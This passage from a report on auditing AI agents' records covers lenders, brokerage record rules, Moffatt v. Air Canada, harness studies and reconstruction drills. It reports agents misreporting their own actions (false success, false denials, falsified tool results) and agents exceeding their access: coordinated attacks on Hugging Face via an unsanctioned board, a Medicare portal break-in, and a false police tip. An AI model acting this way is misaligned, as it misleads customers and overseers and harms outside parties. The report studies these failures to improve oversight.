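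The argument against documenting every dismissed alert is strong when an analyst has to write a page about each one, but much weaker for an agent, whose harness can save the record automatically. At 300 KB per dismissal, 9,200 dismissals take up less than 3 GB. Reviewing the records is the larger burden. At 15 minutes each, rechecking all 9,200 would take 2,300 hours a month, or about 14 full-time employees, while a sample of 600 would take 150 hours, or about one.

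The stronger objection to full records is privacy. Most of these alerts concern innocent people, and the bank could hold thousands of files on dismissed suspicions, some of them for decades. A short statement would expose those customers less, but one like "consistent with the customer's business" would not have helped anyone find the importer's missing register check. The bank should keep the full record, restrict access to it, and stop its agents from treating an old alert as evidence against a customer.

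A large bank can then recheck about 600 random dismissals a month, plus some from groups with a known weakness, such as failed lookups. If a small bank with 300 alerts a month dismisses the same share, it could recheck every dismissal in about 70 hours.

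## Customer communication: proving what the agent said and on what basis

Unlike a dismissed bank alert, which the customer may never hear about, a message from an agent gives the customer a copy of the evidence. If the customer complains, the firm has to establish what its agent wrote and why, and whether the agent did what it promised.

Suppose the refused applicant in the loan case opens the lender's chat window on February 3 and asks about the car loan that appears twice. The agent replies: "I've reopened your application and asked the credit bureau to correct your file." The lender needs to be able to prove five things about this message:

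| What to prove | What proves it | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The exact words delivered | The text that the chat system sent, with its links | The log has the completion, but the harness edited it before delivery |
| The customer's side | Every message and attachment, with times | The log has only a summary of the question |
| The source | The passage the agent read | The log has only the label "help centre" |
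| The version of the source | The passage as it stood that day | Somebody has since corrected the page |
| The promised action | A result from the system that had to carry it out | The log has only the agent's claim |

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

All five mattered in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian dispute over a few hundred dollars. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that travellers who had already flown could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page that excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on November 17, but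 the airline refused to pay.

The tribunal decided the case on very little evidence:

| Question | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| What did the chatbot write? | Moffatt's screenshot, and an email in which an Air Canada employee admitted "misleading words" | The answer was misleading |
| What was the real policy? | The airline's screenshot of part of a web page | It contradicted the chatbot |
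| What was the reduced fare? | Moffatt's account of a phone call | About $380 each way |
| Did the airline's contract terms protect it? | The airline's description of the terms, but not the terms themselves | Not proven |
| Had Moffatt accepted a $200 coupon? | Moffatt's denial | No deduction |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer.

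The gaps in the evidence also counted against the airline. If a party withholds relevant evidence without a good explanation, a tribunal may assume it did so because the evidence would hurt its case. The airline was in the best position to prove its own fares but did not, so the tribunal accepted the $380.

The tribunal awarded $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Its decision also lists the prices behind the damages, without which readers could not have found two errors in the arithmetic. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, which is $1,640.36, but the tribunal used $1,630.36 and wrongly corrected Moffatt's own subtraction. It also put the total reduced price of the outward flight at $474.23, although the three amounts it listed add up to $464.23. Each error reduced the damages by $10, so they should have been $670.88.

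Air Canada would still have lost its case with a full chatbot log, because the chatbot's answer was wrong. But the airline could have used the log to find out how many other grieving travellers had received the same answer. A log also protects a firm against edited screenshots. If a customer had submitted one, Air Canada could have disproved it only with its own record.

The tribunal handles small claims and, as Business Law Today points out, is not a court. Regulators have reached the same position as the tribunal. In guidance from May 2024, FINRA tells American brokerage firms that they are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that enforcement has begun without any new AI rules.

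### What American brokerage firms must keep

The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4, which covers brokerage firms' records, is far more specific about messages than the EU's AI Act. According to eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, a firm must keep every communication it sends or receives that relates to its "business as such", along with any approvals. It must keep these records for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. FINRA's *Books and Records* lists emails, text messages and chat messages among the examples.

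The rule also covers some of the material an agent may base a message on. A firm must keep each compliance and procedures manual, including every revision, until three years after the firm stops using the manual. If an agent takes its answers from such a manual, an investigator can find the version in force when the agent sent the message. This requirement doesn't cover ordinary help pages. The lender in the loan case isn't a brokerage firm, so the rule doesn't bind it, but following the rule would be a reasonable choice.

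Firms can store electronic records in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, which was the only option until an amendment took effect in 2023, according to the SEC. They can now also use a system that allows changes, provided that it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of them and can re-create the original. A chain of hashes would not meet these conditions on its own, because it can't restore the old wording.

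The audit trail must identify the individual who made each change, "if applicable". An agent is not an individual, so a firm whose agent can edit records should also log the agent's name and version. The storage system must automatically check that it stores records completely and accurately, but this check covers only messages that reach it, so it won't detect one that the harness never passed on.

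#### Who has to approve a message

FINRA's Rule 2210 sorts written messages by audience. A message to 25 or fewer retail customers within 30 days is correspondence, and one to more than 25 is a retail communication. Messages only to institutional investors form a third category. A qualified supervisor, called a registered principal, must approve most retail communications before the firm uses them. Firms can review the other two kinds more flexibly.

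Chatbot messages can fall into any of the three categories, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. Recipients are hard to count when an agent writes the messages. If it answers 40 customers' questions about the same fund in a month, each in slightly different words, it may be unclear whether those answers are 40 pieces of correspondence or one retail communication. To decide, the firm needs at least a log that it can search by subject.

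FINRA concedes in *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) that prior approval is hard to apply to AI-generated messages, partly because of their speed and volume. It proposes to let each firm decide, according to risk, which retail communications need approval before use. The firm would have to keep evidence that it followed its own procedures. FINRA also asked firms about the difficulty of keeping records of purely factual automatic messages, such as account balances and order updates. The comment period closed on September 11.

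If FINRA adopts the proposal, fewer messages will have a supervisor's approval on file. That is reasonable, since nobody can read thousands of chat replies before they go out, but firms will rely more on the record of what the agent sent and what it had read.

### Which prompts and drafts count as records

Rule 17a-4 clearly covers the message that reaches the customer, but lawyers disagree about the material behind it:

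| Material | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| The customer's message and the agent's reply | Yes, if they concern the firm's business |
| A supervisor's approval of the reply | Yes |
| An employee's prompt to an AI tool, and the output | Disputed |
| The prompt that a harness assembles, and drafts that nobody sends | Disputed, and harder to call a communication |
| Results of tool calls | Probably not as communications, though other rules may require them |

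Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* presents arguments for and against coverage. One argument against it is that communication takes place between people, so a prompt is more like a search query or a spreadsheet command. Another is that many prompts have only a loose connection to a firm's "business as such", for example when a compliance officer asks for help drafting a procedure.

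On the other hand, a prompt goes to an outside company whose employees may see it, and FINRA already treats chatbot messages to investors as communications. Prompts and outputs can also serve the rule's purpose by showing how a firm reached a decision and where it took shortcuts.

The argument about the outside company's employees is too broad, because it would make every file a firm saves on a rented server a communication. The argument from purpose is better, but it supports changing the rule at least as well as it supports interpreting the current rule to cover prompts. A court ruling from February weakens the "business as such" objection. In *SEC v. Arete*, a firm lost after arguing that the phrase was too vague to enforce and that some of its employees' text messages didn't relate to its securities business. But those messages were between people, so the ruling doesn't settle whether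 a prompt is a communication.

Neither the SEC nor FINRA has settled the question, and FINRA's *GenAI* only suggests that firms consider how to track what their agents do. The industry is pushing for a narrower rule. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, contends that the rule was originally meant to preserve formal, substantive messages to clients. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) blames the current rule for "massive over-retention", based on what it calls small informal surveys of its own industry. The SEC's latest agenda includes possible changes to brokerage firms' record-keeping, Law360 reports.

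A firm whose agent writes to customers should keep the prompts behind the agent's messages, whether or not the rule covers those prompts. With the messages alone, the firm can prove what the agent told a customer but not on what basis. SIFMA does have a point about employees' trivial messages, and few people would need the prompts used to tidy an internal memo.

### The same model in five harnesses

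The harness, the code around the model, also affects what an agent tells customers and does for them. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested this in November by holding the model fixed and changing the harness. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses, for 3,120 conversations with customers of a simulated bank. The bank's forty-section manual had rules adapted from EU law on matters such as withdrawing from a loan, refunding unauthorised payments and marketing.

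Huyut scored each conversation from the actions the agent took and the messages it sent. A case counted as correct if the agent neither broke a rule nor refused something the rules required it to do:

| Harness | What is different | All four models | Qwen3.8-flash-next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | The harness looks everything up first, and the model returns a list of actions and a message | 90.5% | 91.7% |
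| Tool loop | The model calls one tool at a time, with the whole manual in its prompt | 88.8% | 89.7% |
| Policy by search | A tool loop in which the model has to search for the relevant rule | 87.3% | 82.1% |
| Long memory | A tool loop with 80 harmless entries of customer history added | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Reviewer | A tool loop in which the same model, as reviewer, checks each message and each action that changes something | 92.1% | 93.6% |

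The harness made a modest difference on average across the models. The difference was large for Qwen, at 11.5 percentage points, and Qwen ranked first of the four models with a reviewer but last with search. The harness made no detectable difference for DeepSeek-v4.1-flash. The evidence that harnesses affect some models more than others is suggestive, as the test fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.07).

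The reviewer cut rule violations from 9.6% of cases to 6.4% without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests. But about a third of cases involving the customer's right to withdraw from a loan within 14 days went wrong with or without the reviewer. The reviewer was the same model as the agent and probably miscounted the days in the same way, whereas a few lines of ordinary code would count them correctly.

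The models were mid-sized and had their reasoning mode switched off, so stronger ones may do better, especially with dates. The customers were invented, and some of the manual's rules are stricter than the law.

Even so, the study gives a bank a good reason to put the harness version in every record. Suppose a bank approves an agent with a reviewer, and an engineer later removes the reviewer because it nearly doubles the amount of input text the bank pays for. The model name in the log would stay the same. On Huyut's figures, violations would rise by half, and an investigator with only the model name could not connect the rise to the reviewer's removal.

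The version number alone is not enough with the search harness, because the search returns different parts of the manual for different cases. When the search missed every relevant section, the agents broke a rule in 17.1% of cases, compared with 10.3% when it found at least one. The log therefore has to include the passages the search returned.

### When the message contradicts the tool log

An agent's message and its actions can disagree in two ways:

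| | The action took place | The action did not take place |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports it as done** | Accurate report | False success |
| **Agent reports it as not done** | False denial | Accurate refusal |

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false success in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models from eight families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 616 of the failures, or 36%, the agent's last message contained a confident phrase such as "your refund has been processed" and no admission of a problem. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Telecoms was the only domain with such a check, so the results don't prove that the check caused the lower share.

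Advani's label combines a confident phrase with a failed task, so it may include agents that did what they reported but got another part of the task wrong. That might help explain why Huyut found claims of actions the agent hadn't taken in only 0.1% of conversations. The tools in Huyut's bank also never failed, which removed one obvious cause of false success.

Huyut found 287 conversations in which the agent broke a rule. In 26% of these, the agent falsely told the customer that it had not taken the action it had just taken. In a typical case, the agent cancelled a loan after the 14-day window had closed. When the customer asked for an exception, it replied that the window had closed and it couldn't cancel the loan. A reviewer who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

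The rate was highest in the pipeline, at 41%. There the model listed its actions before writing its message, and in several cases it noticed its mistake about the date halfway through the message, when the cancellation was already on the list. The 26% is approximate because two language models did the labelling and because the customer's scripted second message, which assumed a refusal, may have prompted the denial. When Huyut checked 100 conversations blind, the results broadly matched the labels.

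Asking another language model to read the conversation is a poor safeguard. Advani tried five models with several kinds of instructions, and none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple program that counted words and phrases scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen before.

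A firm with a good tool log can look up whether the action took place instead of guessing from the wording. Better still, the harness can use ordinary code to write any sentence that reports an action, based on the tool's result, and have the model write the rest of the message. In the loan case, "I've reopened your application" would then appear only after the lender's case system had confirmed the change. Some actions fail later, such as a refund that the customer's bank returns after two days, so the log needs the final status as well as the first response.

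### Resolving a complaint from the record

Suppose the applicant waits for news, hears nothing, and complains on August 20 with a screenshot of the February message. A lender that deleted its chat logs after six months would have lost this one on August 3. If the lender still has the record, it can proceed like this:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** The lender suspends deletion for case 20417, including the prompt template, the harness version and the help pages in use on February 3.
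2. **Confirm the words.** It compares the screenshot with the text that the chat system delivered, and they match.
3. **Check each promise separately.** The agent tried to reopen the application, but the tool returned "failed: needs staff approval". It never contacted the credit bureau, because it had no tool for doing so.
4. **Find the basis.** The agent had read a help page stating that staff can reopen an application when a credit file is wrong. The page was accurate, but the agent reported a possibility as something it had done.
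5. **Put it right.** The lender reassesses the application without the duplicated payment and tells the applicant what went wrong.
6. **Look for others.** It searches for every conversation in which the agent reported reopening an application and the tool log has no successful call.

The fourth step determines what the lender has to fix, which in this case is the harness. If the help page had been wrong, as Air Canada's chatbot was, the lender would instead have to correct the page and write to everyone who received an answer based on that version.

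For the fifth step, a lender could adopt the standard the tribunal used in *Moffatt*, which is to put the customer in the position they would have been in without the false statement. If the agent had answered honestly in February, it would have told the applicant to ask staff to reopen the case and to dispute the duplicate with the bureau. By August, the six-month limit for having the bureau notify the lender of a correction had passed. The lender should therefore treat the application as if staff had reopened it on February 3, and consider compensation if the delay cost the applicant money.

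Somebody also has to recognise that a message is a complaint. FINRA requires brokerage firms to have procedures for identifying complaints in incoming messages, and an agent that apologises and closes the chat could bypass those procedures. The lender's harness should pass anything that looks like a complaint to a person, who should not rely on the agent's summary.

The tool log can't show whether the applicant relied on the message. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal inferred reliance from the fact that Moffatt applied for the refund within days and kept asking for it. In the loan case, the best evidence may be the applicant's reply on February 3: "Great, then I won't contact the bureau myself."

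## Testing whether the record is good enough

The lender in the loan case learned how good its records were only when the applicant complained in August. It could have learned this earlier with a drill, in which an outsider tries to reconstruct past decisions from the stored record. Ren and colleagues propose a similar test for trading agents, in which a reviewer must reconstruct a single decision from the records alone.

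### A reconstruction drill

The lender could run the drill like this:

1. Someone outside the team that runs the agent draws 20 case numbers at random from the loan application system. A draw from the log would never pick an application that the agent handled without logging anything.
2. An outsider, such as the external auditor, receives everything stored under those numbers and the lender's list of rules. The outsider may not use the live systems or ask the engineers for help.
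3. For each case, the outsider answers the five audit questions: what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy. Each answer either cites an event record or reads "cannot tell".
4. The outsider has five working days for all 20 cases.
5. The lender compares the answers with sources the outsider didn't have, such as the credit bureau's bill, the mail system and the approvers' own recollections.

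The test has a deadline because a lender may have only 30 days to give an applicant its reasons. The deadline also exposes problems unrelated to the log's contents, such as a vendor that takes three weeks to answer a request or an encryption key that only one employee can use.

An outsider who knows how lending works may fill a gap in the record with a plausible guess. To catch this, the lender can remove the credit file from the outsider's copy of one case, much as Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from stored runs. If the outsider still explains where the debt figure came from, the lender should trust the other 19 answers less.

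Twenty cases are enough to find common faults but not rare ones. Even if the outsider reconstructs all 20, up to about 14% of the lender's decisions could be impossible to reconstruct, at 95% confidence. With 60 cases, that figure falls to about 5%.

### Five measurements on 20 applications

Nian and colleagues define metrics that quantify the results. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 20 cases are refusals with the seven steps of the loan case, from reading the application to sending the letter. The outsider finds 133 of the 140 actions in the log. The other seven are six lookups of the policy limit and one approval.

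The outsider finds two more gaps. Each log entry for a credit file request is missing one of its five fields, the returned file. None of the 20 letters is linked to the agent that decided on the refusal.

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage: share of relevant actions that appear in the log | 133 / 140 | 95% |
| Field fidelity: average share of the necessary fields in each recorded action | (113 × 1 + 20 × 0.8) / 133 | 97% |
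| Lifecycle coverage: share of phases that appear in the log | 59 / 60 | 98% |
| Decidable rules: share of rule checks that give an answer | 171 / 200 | 86% |
| Complete responsibility chains: share of relevant actions with an unbroken chain | 113 / 140 | 81% |

The total of 140 has to come from outside the log, because counting only the log's entries would give 133 out of 133, or 100%. Multiplying 20 runs by the usual seven steps isn't safe either, because a run with a retry has more. The lender can instead count credit files on the bureau's bill, completions on the model supplier's bill, letters in the mail system and approvals in the staff system. The application and policy databases should have their own records of who read what.

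Lifecycle coverage counts three phases per case (assessment, approval and letter). The log contains 59 of the 60 phases and is missing one approval. Because 90% coverage could mean one missing step or a thousand, Nian and colleagues pair this metric with a "gap burden", the total length of the missing phases, which is one step here.

For the fourth metric, suppose the lender has ten rules that a machine could check, which makes 200 checks across 20 cases. The outsider can't complete 29 of them:

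- 20 checks of a rule against counting the same account twice, because the log has no credit files
- six checks that the agent used the current policy limit, because the lookups are missing
- three checks of rules about approvals, all in the case with no recorded approval

The last metric is the strictest. An action passes only if the record links it all the way back to the person or firm that started the chain, and an unrecorded action fails. Excluding the seven missing actions and the 20 unlinked letters, 113 actions pass.

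### What a high average can hide

The worst fault is that the log contains no credit files, so nobody could find a duplicated payment in any of the 20 cases. The 97% score for field fidelity, the second highest in the table, does not reflect this.

The missing approval hardly affects the scores either. It lowers coverage by one action in 140, or 0.7 percentage points, but it may mean that the lender refused an applicant without the approval its own rules require. Nian and colleagues let each firm define which actions are relevant, so the lender could also hide the gap by leaving approvals off the list. It would then have 114 recorded actions out of 120, which is still 95%.

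Pooling the cases causes part of the problem. Nian and colleagues define the metrics for one run at a time. The run with the missing approval scores 6/7, or 86%, but so do the six runs with a missing policy lookup, so the lender can't tell from the score alone which run to worry about. Their formula also gives a run with no relevant actions a score of 100%, so the lender should leave such runs out of any average.

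Reporting each kind of action separately is better, because "approvals: 19 of 20" and "credit files with contents: 0 of 20" would alarm the manager, while 95% and 97% do not.

Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable only if each metric reaches its own threshold, so a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another. They leave the thresholds open, so the lender could require 100% for approvals, letters and the data behind a refusal, and accept less for harmless lookups. The lender would then need to investigate any missing approval, letter or refusal data as a failure, whatever the average score.

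### The Auditability Card

A lender that buys its agent would like to know about such gaps before it signs the contract. Nian and colleagues propose a one-page disclosure, the Auditability Card, with one question for each of the five audit questions and a sixth about missing logs. They filled in a partial card for their gateway, Aegis. The right-hand column applies the same questions to the loan agent after the drill, assuming that its log has a hash chain:

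| Question | Aegis | Loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with arguments, output, time and decision | All seven steps, with gaps; no credit file contents |
| Which phases does the record cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation | Assessment, approval and letter |
| Which rules can a machine check? | Configurable rules, with each decision stored | Nine of the ten, in most cases |
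| How much of the responsibility chain is available? | The immediate executor and the session, but only part of the chain before that | No link from letter to refusal |
| What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain | A hash chain |
| What happens when logs are missing? | No built-in recovery | Bills and the mail system show that a step took place, but not its contents |

A supplier filling in the card has to give an answer that the buyer can later hold it to. A sales brochure would probably leave out an unflattering entry such as "No built-in recovery."

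However, a card describes how a system should work. Nian and colleagues want agent frameworks to generate part of the card automatically from their settings. The loan agent's settings would show that it logs approvals, but it did so in only 19 out of 20 cases. A lender should therefore ask for the card before buying a system and run the drill afterwards.

### The scan of six open-source projects

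Nian and colleagues used a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) as evidence of how common these weaknesses are. Agent Audit, a program built by some of the same researchers, analyzed the projects' source code without running it and reported 617 security findings. It rated 269 of them (44%) as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept whatever the language model sends them without checking it.

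These are security flaws rather than gaps in a log. The researchers argue that a system that doesn't check its tools' inputs can't produce trustworthy records of what those tools did. This is plausible for some flaws, since an attacker who can take over a tool may also be able to falsify its log. But a tool could log unchecked input accurately, and a secure tool could fail to log anything. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent discards some of the model's replies, which is much more direct evidence about auditability than security findings are.

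Nian and colleagues call the scan a conservative lower bound, which is hard to accept without knowing how many of the findings are real. Only 134 of the 617 were in the program's highest confidence tier. When they used a later version of the program on another project, the personal assistant OpenClaw, it produced 680 findings but classified 615 of them (90%) as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw is designed to give its extensions wide powers. The false-alarm rate for the six projects could be very different, but the 617 findings are best treated as places to check. The researchers themselves list predicting gaps in the record from source code as an unsolved problem.

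### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when many of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company to reconstruct what the agents had done.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

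The investigators had two main records. One was a copy of the message board, with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

METR tested how complete its transcripts were by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. This works like checking the lender's log against the bureau's bill, because the board supplied the total and the transcripts were the record under test. METR concluded that its transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Most transcripts had small pieces missing, though, so they captured only a little over 90% of the activity itself. With a sample of 100, a figure of 90% could be off by about six points either way.

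Neither record was complete or fully trustworthy:

- **Other channels.** Some agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the messages sent through the same internal system, and METR did not check this figure closely.
- **Times.** The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR worked out a way to estimate them and tested it on 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved the exact times.
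- **False entries.** In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the result of at least one tool call. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.
- **Late copying.** OpenAI copied the board on July 20, by which time agents had gained enough access to alter it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed anything important.

METR could not read millions of pages in six days, so it relied heavily on AI agents, which cost about $400,000 in model usage. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. One of METR's agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. METR caught these errors and expects there were others.

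The investigators also needed more help than the outsider in the lender's drill would get. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and came back twice for more data. They first took "PHASEONE" in the messages to be a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A lender can spare its auditor this confusion by storing a list of its agents, tools and abbreviations with the log.

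OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, agreed the seven questions in advance and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that the removals took out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also admits that, while drafting, it was conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem were outside the scope, so METR could say which models took part but not which decisions at OpenAI made the attack possible.

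METR's findings about what the agents did are still credible, because METR tested its records and published the gaps it found. But they answer the question of responsibility only for the models. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation, including whether training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

### Unread records: the Medicare portal and the police tip

Two other incidents from the same summer had much simpler facts, but the people affected waited months to hear about them.

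On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review spanning billions of runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, on September 10.

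The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where the agency's staff found it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. The prime minister complained about the delay (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the prime minister said much the same (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

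The other incident took place on July 18, during an automated test at Anthropic. Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and falsely claimed to have seen someone near the scene. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

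| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | June 19 | July 18 |
| The developer found it in its records | By August 12 | September 28 |
| The developer told the agency | September 10 | October 7 |
| Time to find it | At most 54 days | 72 days |
| Time to report it | At least 29 days | 9 days |

The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, while the evidence was in its logs but nobody had read it. The police had a record too. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that officers found the tip in the website's records after Anthropic told them about it. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic's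 *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to find the breach, and it then took at least another 29 to tell the agency. More detailed logging would not have shortened either delay, and the second was a failure to report. The Hugging Face transcripts are different because parts of them are missing, and further reading cannot recover those parts.

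These failures need different remedies. If records are missing, the lender has to change its harness or its contracts. If records exist but go unread, it has to get people or software to review them. If it finds errors but doesn't tell applicants, it needs a rule about who must tell them and by when.

None of the audit metrics would show whether anyone had read the log. Nian and colleagues define "audit detection latency" as the time from a violation to the earliest point at which someone *could* detect it from the record. For the police tip, that could be close to zero, since the evidence may have been in the log from the first day.

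### Timing the reading and the reporting

In the loan case, the agent's failure to reopen the application was recorded in the tool log, but nobody looked at the entry for 198 days, until the complaint. The lender would have passed a reconstruction drill on this conversation, but the applicant would still have waited because nobody was checking the log.

The lender can extend the drill by planting an invented application with a duplicated debt, as in the test of its approvers. This time it measures how long the review team takes to notice the error, and how much longer it takes somebody to draft a correction to the applicant. If nobody has noticed after 30 days, the lender knows that its log mainly stores records and does little to help staff catch errors.

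No firm can have people review everything its agents do. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a review of more than 141,000 transcripts found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic announced those results on July 30, twelve days after the false tip, but the tip did not come to light for another two months. A review of one kind of test is unlikely to find problems in another.

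It makes more sense to start with actions that leave the firm, such as letters, payments and submitted forms, because there are far fewer of them than completions and they are the ones that affect other people. Ordinary code can compare each action with the rules and the tool's result. That check would have caught the false message to the applicant on the day the agent sent it.

The police tip would have been harder to catch with code. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A program can detect a form submission but cannot reliably detect false contents, so a person has to read a sample of these submissions soon after the agent makes them.
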